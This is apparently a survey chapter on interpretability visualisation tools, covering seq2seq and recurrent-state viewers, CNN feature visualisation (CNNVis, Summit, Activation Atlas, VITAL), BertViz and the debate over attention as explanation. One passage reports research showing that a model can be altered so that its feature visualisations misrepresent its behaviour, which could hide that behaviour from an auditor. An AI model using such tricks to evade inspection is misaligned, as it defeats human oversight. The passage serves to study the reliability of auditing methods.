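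The tool divides translation into five stages. The encoder turns the source words into vectors, and the decoder produces vectors for the translation so far. Attention then determines how much each source word contributes to the next target word. A prediction step gives each possible next word a probability. Finally, beam search builds the sentence by keeping the *K* most probable partial translations at each step, because the most probable next word may lead to a worse sentence.

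The vectors from the first two stages are hard to read, so the tool shows similar examples. It stores the vectors from 50,000 training sentences and, when the user picks a vector, lists the sentences whose vectors are most similar to it. The designers tried adding line charts like those in LSTMVis, but their expert users rejected them as too noisy.

One of the paper's cases starts with the German sentence "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird". It means that the longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets. The model's translation ended with "when it gets to the streets", without the word "dark". The user checked the stages in turn:

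| Stage | What the tool displayed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Training sentences with vectors similar to that of "dunkel" | Mostly similar uses of the word, so no fault |
| Decoder | Training sentences with vectors similar to those at "gets" and "streets" | Often followed by "dark" or "darker", so no fault |
| Attention | Lines from target words to source words, with width for weight | A strong line to "dunkel" at the right point, so no fault |
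| Prediction | The most probable next words, with bars | "to" slightly ahead of "dark" |
| Beam search | A tree of the partial translations that the search kept | "dark" never appeared in it |

The user then clicked on "dark" in the list of next words, which forced the search to use it, and the model completed the sentence correctly. Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the likely cause of the error was a search that kept too few alternatives. The click shows only that the model could produce the right sentence once "dark" was in place. The user could have raised *K* to test whether a wider search would find that sentence without the click. The prediction stage also contributed to the error, which would not have occurred if "dark" had been slightly more probable than "to".

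Users can intervene at other points. Clicking a source word brings up words with similar vectors, and choosing one produces a new translation beside the old one. A user can also type in a different source sentence, or fix the beginning of the translation and let the model continue. To edit attention, the user picks a target word, clicks the source words that should count for more and applies the change, which overwrites the model's attention weights for that target word. The paper demonstrates this on a model that converts dates to a standard format. Attention for the last digits of a year was split between two input characters, and the user moved it to one of them to see how the output changed.

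The same date model was used to compare two inputs, "March 21, 2000" and "May 21, 2000", which begin with the same two letters. For the month, the model attended to "r" and "c" in "March" and to "y" in "May", and the encoder's vectors for the two dates diverged at these letters. At the "a" of "May", where the letters so far fit both months, the most similar training examples were split almost equally between May and March.

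### Newer recurrent models

Transformers have since displaced LSTMs in language processing, and visualisation research has shifted too. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026), a survey of tools from the previous ten years, lists recurrent networks and LSTMs among the main subjects of 2016–18. Transformers and large language models replaced them from 2022 onwards and are the most common subject in the survey overall.

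Recurrence has returned in state-space models such as Mamba and linear-attention models such as Gated DeltaNet. Like earlier recurrent networks, they keep a running state of fixed size, so they need less computation than ordinary attention to process long texts. Some recent language models combine these recurrent layers with attention layers. According to Qwen's model card, the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-9B repeat a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer, so 24 of them are recurrent.

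LSTMVis could in principle plot these models, since it needs only a series of vectors, but their states are too large in practice. According to the configuration file on Hugging Face, each recurrent layer of Qwen3.5-9B has 32 heads, with keys and values of 128 coordinates each. Each head stores a 128 × 128 matrix, so the state of one layer has 32 × 128 × 128 = 524,288 numbers. That is about 800 times as many as in a layer of the Penn Treebank LSTM and about 1,000 times LSTMVis's practical limit.

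Single entries of such a matrix are also less likely to mean anything. In simplified form, a head stores a token by multiplying every coordinate of its key by every coordinate of its value. A key of (0.6, 0.8) and a value of (5, 10) give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \times 5 & 0.6 \times 10 \\ 0.8 \times 5 & 0.8 \times 10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

A later token with the query (0.6, 0.8) retrieves the value (5, 10), since 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10. Neither 5 nor 10 is among the four stored numbers, and the model then adds the matrices of later tokens to them. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reports a similar result for small Mamba models trained to recall pairs of items. Their raw state showed no clear pattern, but projecting it onto the vocabulary gave a readable one. The paper provides static figures, not a tool.

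Most available viewers draw something that looks like attention instead of the state itself. This works because the state changes by simple multiplication and addition. Suppose a model halves its state at each step, adds the new input and outputs the result. After three inputs the output is *x*<sub>3</sub> + 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.25*x*<sub>1</sub>, and a program can draw 1, 0.5 and 0.25 as the weights of the three positions. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, worked out such weights for Mamba, where the multipliers depend on the input. Unlike ordinary attention weights, these are not shares, because they need not add up to 1 (those in the example add up to 1.75). A small web viewer, the *Granite 4.0 Mamba-2 Interpretability Tool*, uses this method to draw the 28 Mamba-2 layers of an IBM model alongside its four transformer layers. *Visual Attention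 Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) describes a similar tool for image models, which plots the attention patterns of 1,000 images as points, with similar patterns close together. Both tools show which inputs contribute to an output, but not what the state contains.

Other tools leave out the recurrent layers altogether. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, offers an attention-head browser called HeadVis for Qwen3.5-9B. Its menu lists only the eight attention layers (3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31). In the hybrid models that *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examined, attention layers look up information, but recurrent layers help determine what they look up. The recurrent layers carry the target of the search and construct the vector from which the attention layer forms its query. A user who sees only the attention layers would therefore see where the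 model found information but not how the search for it was set up.

The RWKV Explainer, an adaptation of Transformer Explainer, is meant for learning how these models work. It runs a recurrent model with 169 million parameters in the browser and displays each step of the calculation, but it can't search a dataset for similar states. The options for research are mostly code. TransformerLens, a widely used library for recording and changing activations, added a few hybrid models and two Mamba designs in April 2026. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls this support "rough" and a proof of concept. The recurrentlens package includes a page for exploring learned features in Mamba, but in 2026 it was at an early stage and came without any trained features. None of these tools offers LSTMVis's combination of selecting a phrase, seeing which parts of the state are active and searching a dataset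 for similar cases.

The nearest equivalent to an interpretable hidden unit may be a learned feature of the state. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained a second model to break the state of one head into simple matrices, each with the same form as the update that a single token makes. In a small Qwen3.5 model, one such matrix was active at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another at pieces of newly introduced names. Young also tested the matrices by replacing the model's own update with the learned matrix. At 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions, this changed the model's output less than deleting the update did. However, when Young repeated the training from different random starting points, fewer than 1 per cent of the features came out the same, and in a larger Qwen model the replacement did no better than chance.

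## Seeing what the channels of an image network respond to

LSTMVis searches for text that activates a group of hidden units, and similar tools search for images that activate part of an image network. Most of these tools work on convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The results from one kernel form a map called a channel, which has high values wherever the image contains the pattern that the kernel detects. For example, a kernel with weights −1 and 1 turns a row of pixels with brightness 2, 2, 9, 9 into 0, 7, 0, so it responds to the edge between the 2s and the 9s. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) animates this calculation in the browser for learners.

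### Photographs that activate a channel

The simplest way to see what a channel responds to is to run many photographs through the network and look at those that activate it most. A channel has a value at every position, so the program first has to reduce these values to one number per photograph. Suppose a channel has the values 9, 0, 0, 0 on one photograph and 3, 3, 3, 3 on another. The first photograph ranks higher by maximum (9 against 3) and the second by average (3 against 2.25). This is because the maximum favours a strong response in one place, while the average favours a response across the whole image.

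Photographs are easy to understand, but they contain many things at once. A dog's eyes usually appear with the rest of its face, so nine photographs of dogs may not show whether a channel responds to the eyes or the face.

### Images made to activate a channel

Feature visualisation makes a new image instead of searching for one. ("Feature" here means any pattern a unit responds to, not a direction found by a second model.) *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic objective. If *a*(*x*) is the channel's activation for an image *x*, the program looks for

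$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

It usually starts from random noise and changes all the pixels slightly, over and over, in the direction that raises the activation:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

The gradient ∂*a*/∂*x* measures how quickly the activation rises as each pixel gets brighter, and η sets the size of the step. For a unit with two input pixels and weights 2 and −1, the gradient is (2, −1) whenever the unit is active. At (0.5, 0.5), the activation is 0.5. One step with η = 0.1 changes the pixels to (0.7, 0.4) and raises the activation to 1.

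In a real network this procedure mostly produces noise. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which introduced the version that most later studies test, describes the results as full of fine, meaningless patterns that the network responds to strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. The program therefore needs regularisation, a restriction that keeps the image closer to a natural one. It can penalise fine detail, though this also removes real edges. It can shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes are rewarded. It can also use a second model trained on real images, which gives the most realistic results but makes it hard to tell which details come from the network under study.

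*SALVE* (2025) combines random changes of this kind with two penalties, giving an objective of the form

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[a(x) - \lambda_1 \lVert x\rVert_2^2 - \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(x)\right]$$

The first penalty discourages large pixel values. The second, total variation, measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. The rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 have the same first penalty, but their total variations are 3 and 1, so the objective favours the smoother row. The researcher chooses λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>, so the picture depends on that choice as well as on the network.

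*Feature Visualization* argues for synthetic images on the grounds that they separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. A single image can still mislead. One channel's image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel responded to the top of a dog's head. When the program had to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better description. The photographs that activated the channel were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

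Some channels have no single description, such as one in the same network that responded to cats, foxes and cars. *SALVE* addresses this by making images for features that a second model has learned, rather than for single channels.

### Clusters of units in CNNVis

Pictures of single channels don't show how the channels work together. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, which groups a network's units (called neurons in the paper) and draws the connections between groups. The program computes each unit's average activation on each class of training images, then uses a clustering algorithm to group units with similar averages across the classes. It draws each cluster as a rectangle filled with image patches that strongly activate the cluster's units.

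Lines between clusters represent weights. CNNVis averages positive and negative weights separately, since weights of 0.5 and −0.5 would otherwise average to 0 and hide two strong connections. It bundles strong lines of similar weight and hides weak ones by default.

One expert used CNNVis to find out why training had got stuck. He had changed the output and loss functions of a network for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. When he coloured the lines by how much each weight was changing, most were barely visible, which meant that training had almost stopped. When he coloured them by the weights themselves, he saw that most weights were negative. Another view showed clusters in which every unit had zero activation on every class.

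The inputs to each layer were never negative, so the mostly negative weights produced negative sums, which the activation function turned into zeros. A unit with zero output receives no updates to its weights. The expert added batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's sums before the activation function, and the network then trained to an error of 9.43 per cent, compared with 11.33 per cent for the original design. The result supports his diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because batch normalisation speeds up training in many networks.

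### One graph per class in Summit

CNNVis draws one graph for the whole network, while *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) draws a separate graph for each class of images. The *Summit* graphs cover nine layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their nodes are channels, rather than the learned features used as nodes in attribution graphs for language models.

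Summit first aggregates activations. For each photograph in a class, it finds the maximum activation of every channel in a layer and keeps the strongest channels that together make up no more than 3 per cent of the sum of these maxima. If the maxima add up to 1,000 and the four strongest channels have maxima of 12, 10, 8 and 7, it keeps the first three, which add up to 30. It then counts how many photographs it kept each channel for. A channel that it kept for 700 photographs of tench, a kind of fish, has a score of 700 for that class.

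The second step aggregates influences between neighbouring layers. A channel's map is a sum of contributions, one from each channel in the layer before. Summit computes each contribution by applying the relevant part of the kernel to the earlier channel, which is the convolutional version of multiplying an activation by a weight. It then takes the maximum value of each contribution, records the five largest contributors to each later channel, and again counts how often each appears across the images in the class. Because this method selects the largest positive values, it tends to miss channels that suppress a later one.

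The full graph has a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand connections. Summit scores the channels with a version of PageRank, an algorithm that scores a node by its links to other high-scoring nodes, and keeps only the top-scoring channels in each layer. It draws each channel as a synthetic image, sized by its count, and shows ten photograph patches when the user points at it. It draws a thicker line for a connection that was among the strongest for more photographs.

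The graph for "tench" contained many channels for fingers, hands and people, and none for fish until a middle layer. Hohman and colleagues checked the training photographs of tench and found that most showed a person holding the fish. The graph for lionfish, which have venomous spines and which people rarely hold, had no channels for people.

Using Summit, Hohman and colleagues found that many photographs of tench show people holding the fish, and they concluded that the network uses people to recognise a tench. The activation counts don't establish this, because hands would activate a hand channel in these photographs even if the network ignored that channel when choosing the class. Covering the hands and measuring the score for "tench" would test the conclusion directly. Strong activation can also be uninformative. Five channels were highly active whatever the image showed, including one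 that responded to the image's frame, and Hohman and colleagues had to exclude them from all the graphs.

### Activation Atlas and OpenAI Microscope

Two other projects published large collections of feature visualisations. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) maps combinations of channels in InceptionV1. The researchers ran one million photographs through the network and recorded all of a layer's channels at one random position in each. They arranged these vectors on a plane so that similar ones were close together, divided the plane into a grid, and made a synthetic image for the average vector in each cell. Animal heads appear in one region of a middle layer's atlas and text in another. The atlas also helped explain why a picture of a baseball could change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". The atlas covers only activations from the sampled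 photographs, and a smooth path across the map may not be smooth in the original space.

OpenAI's *Microscope* is a catalogue of visualisations of every significant layer and neuron in eight image networks. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) reported its release in April of that year. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the Atlas or Microscope. Both cover fixed sets of older models, so someone studying a newer network would have to generate their own images.

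### Do synthetic images help people predict a channel?

If synthetic images isolate the cause of a response, people who see them should be able to predict what else will activate the channel. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a channel and chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent with photographs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 gave the same pattern. The task may favour photographs, since a photograph is easier to match to another photograph than to a synthetic image.

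Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later tested the claim about causes more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took two copies of a photograph, covered a different part of each, and asked people which copy activated the channel more. People were right 60 per cent of the time with no reference images, 68 per cent with synthetic images, and 66 to 67 per cent with the alternatives, which included ordinary photographs and a mixture of both types. Synthetic images therefore had no clear advantage over the alternatives on the kind of question they are meant to help with most.

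*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine models in a similar way and found that neither more parameters nor more training data made units easier for people to interpret.

### When the image and the behaviour come apart

A synthetic image can be completely wrong about how a unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a small circuit that produces such images on purpose. It contains a classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, including the noise that the optimisation starts from. The classifier determines which of two existing units a new unit copies. With a unit for feathers and one for doughnuts, the numbers might be:

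| Input | Feather unit | Doughnut unit | Classifier | New unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthetic image of a doughnut | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The new unit detects feathers in photographs, but feature visualisation produces an image of a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues applied the circuit to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer, accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second method made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same image, with no loss of accuracy. It works because synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. Both methods require altering the model, so the main practical risk is that a company could hide a model's behaviour from an auditor.

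Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They compared the activations from synthetic images for its output classes with those from photographs of the same class. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, synthetic images scored around 0, which means that a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of cats in those layers as a photograph of pizza would be.

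Some difference in early layers is harmless, because a synthetic image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but argue that the similarity should return in the middle layers, where channels respond to parts of objects. The check covers only images for output classes, so it doesn't directly show how reliable Summit's or Microscope's images for inner channels are.

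The method also has a mathematical limit. Two channels can both be least active on a black image and most active on a white one, while a grey image activates one almost fully and the other hardly at all. You can't tell these channels apart from pictures of their extremes. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs that activate a channel most and least doesn't guarantee a correct prediction even of whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proof doesn't establish how often the method fails on trained networks.

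They still consider feature visualisation useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it. They recommend combining it with photographs and other methods. The 82 per cent accuracy in the study by Borowski and colleagues supports using feature visualisation to form hypotheses. Photographs can also mislead, because someone who can alter a model can manipulate which ones activate a unit most.

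### Matching real activations

A newer alternative to maximising the activation, described in *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), is to adjust an image until the activations it causes in several layers have a similar distribution to those from real images. Suppose a channel has the values 2, 9, 4 on the synthetic image and 0, 1, 5 on a real one. The program matches them by rank, which gives target values of 0, 5, 1, and changes the image to reduce the differences. Repeated patterns, a common fault of older methods, would cause too many high values and so increase these differences. For inner channels, the program also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the channel being visualised, so that grass behind an animal doesn't appear just because it was in the real images.

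VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than those of older methods. For one network, a separate image model correctly classified 66.6 per cent of VITAL's images, compared with 12.9 per cent for MACO, a leading older method, and 69.1 per cent for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also got higher ratings than those of older methods, and participants' descriptions of them were closer to the correct class.

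A recognisable image may still misrepresent what a channel responds to. VITAL's images should do better on the check by Geirhos and colleagues, but partly because the method directly optimises for activations similar to those photographs produce. It also gives up some of the independence from photographs that was the original argument for synthetic images. To draw an inner channel, it first finds the photograph patches that activate the channel most, and a user could look at those patches instead.

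## Viewing attention on a single text

BertViz draws a transformer's attention weights for one text. Vig based it on a viewer that Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, made in 2017, and that Google distributed with its Tensor2Tensor library. Jones designed the viewer for models, such as translation models, that have one stack of layers for the source text and another for the output. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* describes how Vig extended the viewer to support GPT-2 and BERT, which each have only one stack, and added two views to Jones's original one.

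### The head view and the model view

The head view, which closely follows Jones's design, prints the text twice in two columns. Lines run from the tokens on the left, which gather information, to the tokens on the right, which supply it. Thicker lines show larger attention weights. Each head in a layer has its own colour, so a user can overlay several heads. Selecting a token hides the lines from all the others. For BERT, which can take two sentences as input, a filter can show only the lines from one sentence to the other.

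Some patterns are easy to see. On "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", one head in GPT-2 small links each word to the one before it, while another spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier words, except the first. Vig also found heads that picked out list items, verbs or acronyms, and saw similar patterns in the same heads on other inputs, though the paper gives no counts.

The model view shows all the heads at once as a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so its grid has 384 thumbnails. They are too small to read, but the patterns in them are recognisable. A head that attends to the previous token appears as parallel slanting lines, and one that attends to the first token appears as lines converging on a single point. Clicking on a thumbnail enlarges it and shows the words.

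### Working through the neuron view

The neuron view breaks a single attention weight down into the numbers that produced it. The user picks a token, and the tool shows that token's query, the key of every token it can attend to, their product coordinate by coordinate, the sum of those products, and the weight after softmax. (A neuron here is one coordinate of a query or key.)

Take a head with only four coordinates, a query of (2, 1, 0, −1) and two tokens to attend to:

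| Step | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Key | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 1) |
| Query × key, by coordinate | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, −1) |
| Sum (dot product) | 3 | 0 |
| Divided by √4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The last row comes from *e*<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 4.48 and *e*<sup>0</sup> = 1, since 4.48 / 5.48 ≈ 0.82. In the row of products, the first coordinate contributes 2 of the difference of 3 between the two sums (2 against 0), and the fourth contributes 1 (0 against −1). The second coordinate adds 1 to both sums, and the third adds 0 to both because the query is 0 there.

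Zeroing the query's coordinates one at a time confirms this. Without the first coordinate, the first token's weight drops from 0.82 to 0.62. Without the fourth it drops to 0.73, and without the second it stays at 0.82. In BertViz the second coordinate would be blue, the colour for positive values, in both rows. A strongly coloured cell therefore affects the weights only if the colour varies from token to token, so comparing cells down a column is more useful than looking for the brightest ones.

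### Three uses that Vig demonstrated

In the first use, Vig looked for gender bias in GPT-2 small by giving it the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and the same prompt ending in "He". The model continued the first as if "She" were the nurse and the second as if "He" were the doctor. The head view showed one head in which "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". This suggests where a bias might arise, but the evidence is one pair of prompts and one head chosen by eye. Vig didn't disable the head to see whether the continuations changed, or swap the two professions to rule out an effect of word order.

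For the second use, Vig looked for heads that might help decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Given "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug", some of BERT's heads, such as layer 3, head 0, attend between the sentences, which appears in the model view as a cross-hatched thumbnail. The grid makes such heads quick to find, but the example doesn't include a model that detects paraphrases, so it can't show that one would depend on these heads.

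The third use is to explain a pattern as well as find it. In layer 1, head 10 of GPT-2 small, attention falls steadily with distance from the selected token. The neuron view showed nearly identical queries at every position except the first, which suggests that the head's attention depends little on what the words are. At a few coordinates, the product of query and key shrank with distance, and these coordinates seemed to account for most of the decline in attention. Vig proposed that changing them could lengthen or shorten the head's reach, for example to suit a scientific text or a children's story, but didn't try it. All three uses illustrate what a person can notice with the tool, but none tests what the model relies on.

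### Getting the weights out of a current model

BertViz runs in a Jupyter or Colab notebook and needs a model that returns its attention weights. According to PyPI's *BertViz*, the package page for version 1.4.1, users should load a model from Hugging Face's library with the option `output_attentions=True`. This may not be enough on recent models, because fused attention code such as FlashAttention computes the softmax and the weighted average together, in small blocks, and never stores the full grid of weights. This saves time and memory but leaves BertViz with nothing to draw. The user then has to select the library's plain implementation by setting `attn_implementation="eager"` when loading the model. It is slower but performs the same calculation, apart from rounding.

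Long texts also need a lot of memory. For BERT-Large, 128 tokens give 384 × 128² ≈ 6.3 million weights, or about 25 MB at four bytes each. With 512 tokens, the total is 16 times as large, about 100 million weights and 400 MB. According to its PyPI page, BertViz may run slowly on long inputs, and Colab may disconnect. The `include_layers` option helps by restricting the display to a few layers. BertViz counts layers and heads from 0, so "layer 3, head 0" is the first head of the fourth layer, which matters when comparing results with a tool that counts from 1.

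The neuron view works only with special versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa that come with the package, because Hugging Face's standard code doesn't return queries and keys. Someone studying a Llama or Qwen model can use the other two views but can't break a weight down in this way without writing code.

Dodrio, which Wang, Turko and Chau released in 2021, added linguistic information to help users choose which heads to examine. BertViz's model view gives all heads equal prominence, so users have to spot interesting shapes themselves. Dodrio's overview colours each head by whether its attention lines up better with the grammatical links in a sentence, such as that between a verb and its subject, or with the words that most influence the prediction according to a gradient-based score. A user can then open a head and compare its attention with the sentence's grammatical structure, or view the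 attention as a network of tokens, which is easier to read for longer sentences than two columns of lines. A head whose attention closely matches the grammar is worth examining further, but the model may not use that head's output for anything grammatical.

### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Readers can easily mistake a thick line from "She" to "nurse" for the reason behind the model's continuation. Three papers from 2019 examined whether attention weights support such explanations, mostly by studying classifiers simpler than transformers. In these classifiers, an encoder, usually a recurrent network, turns the words into vectors. The classifier then uses attention weights to compute a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer makes a prediction from that average.

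Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention weights should give different predictions. They compared attention with the gradient, which is how quickly the output changes with a word's input while attention stays fixed, and with the change in the output after removing the word. To compare rankings they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For example, four words form six pairs, so if two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

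With a recurrent encoder, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of removing words. With an encoder that processed each word separately, the averages for gradients were higher, from 0.48 to 0.84.

Jain and Wallace then took trained models and shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and they often found such weights. On one negative review, the original model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. They found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights for this review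 changed the output by a median of 0.006.

Very different attention weights can produce the same prediction. Suppose three words have vectors that the final layer would score at −5, −4 and −5, where negative numbers mean a negative review. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of −4.9, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Both correspond to a probability of about 0.01. Similar scores are likely in a recurrent encoder, because the vector at "was" also holds information about the words around it, so moving attention away from "waste" doesn't remove that word's influence. Consistent with this, changing the weights did change the prediction for hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are decisive.

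In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the final layer again. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers. Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that the weights reflect importance. But in the recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84 to 90 per cent of the texts.

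They next removed weights one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing the largest weights first should change the decision quickly. This usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ordering by gradients often took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models with no encoder, where each vector represents just one word, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results and suggests that much of the problem comes from the encoder mixing words together.

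Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text, without requiring that any trained model could produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a search can be expected to find alternatives when an average film review has 179 words and there is only one output number to match, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four tests of their own on the recurrent classifiers.

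They first trained models that had to weight all words equally. The F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, hardly fell on the two news datasets, for instance from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. Attention contributed little there, so they dropped both datasets. On the diabetes records the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Next they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much this alone changed attention. Attention was stable on SST, a set of short film-review sentences, but varied considerably for patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights for that group less surprising.

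They also gave fixed attention weights to a much simpler model that saw each word without its context. If the weights carry information about which words matter, they should help this model too:

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
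| From the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights gave better F1 scores than equal or self-learned weights on every dataset. The bottom row uses weights from the last test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new model *a* to copy the predictions of the base model *b* while attending to different words:

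$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the difference between the predictions, the second measures the difference between the attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards the second. This is harder than Jain and Wallace's search because one set of trained parameters has to work for every text, but it partly succeeded. On IMDb, one model's attention was at a distance of 0.405 from the base model's, out of a maximum of 0.69, and its F1 score was 0.906, against 0.902 for the base model. Its weights were less extreme than those found one text at a time, and the table shows that weights from such models were mostly poor guides for the simple model.

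Attention in these classifiers was not arbitrary, but a model with quite different attention could make almost the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible (it makes sense to people) or faithful (it reflects how the model reached its output). Their test with the simple model shows that the weights contain useful information about words in general, but not that a large weight caused a particular prediction, which is what a BertViz user usually wants to know.

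That inference is harder with a transformer. The attention layer in the 2019 classifiers came just before the answer, but most heads in GPT-2 small have several more layers after them. In later layers, the vector at "nurse" may also hold information from every earlier position. Methods such as attention rollout try to trace that information back to the words it came from, which the lines for a single head can't show.

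### Thick lines to small vectors

An attention weight is only one of two factors in what a head passes on. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of a head at position *i* as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) is the vector that the head would add if it gave position *j* a weight of 1. They proposed measuring the length of α<sub>ij</sub> *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) in place of α<sub>ij</sub>. In one of BERT's heads, the length of *f*(*x*) ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. At those extremes, a weight of 0.8 on the shortest vector contributes a length of 0.77, while a weight of 0.1 on the longest contributes 1.27. BertViz would draw the first line much thicker.

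This matters most for the tokens with the thickest lines. BERT's input contains a separator token, [SEP], which marks the end of each passage and receives a lot of attention. On 992 extracts from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69 between the weight on [SEP] and the length of its vector. Large weights therefore tended to go with short vectors, and the contribution from [SEP] was generally small. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). More common words also had shorter vectors, but attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency. A picture of the weights therefore overstates the contribution of common words as well as that of separators.

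The length is a better guide than the weight but is still incomplete, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and later layers may not use what a head adds. BertViz shows neither the length nor the direction of these vectors. Vig's paper listed value vectors as something to add, but the documentation for version 1.4.1 still describes a neuron view with only queries and keys.

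### Attention parked on the first token

In most language models, the thickest lines lead to the first token, whatever it is. Vig noticed this in GPT-2 and called it "null attention", but it is now usually called an attention sink, a term that became established with StreamingLLM, a 2023 method for processing very long texts (*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, 2026). Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that on a typical prompt almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token, a special marker for the start of the text. They also found that heads giving this token an average weight above 0.8 made up 46 per cent of all heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, 73 per cent in the 70-billion version and 78 per cent in the 405-billion version.

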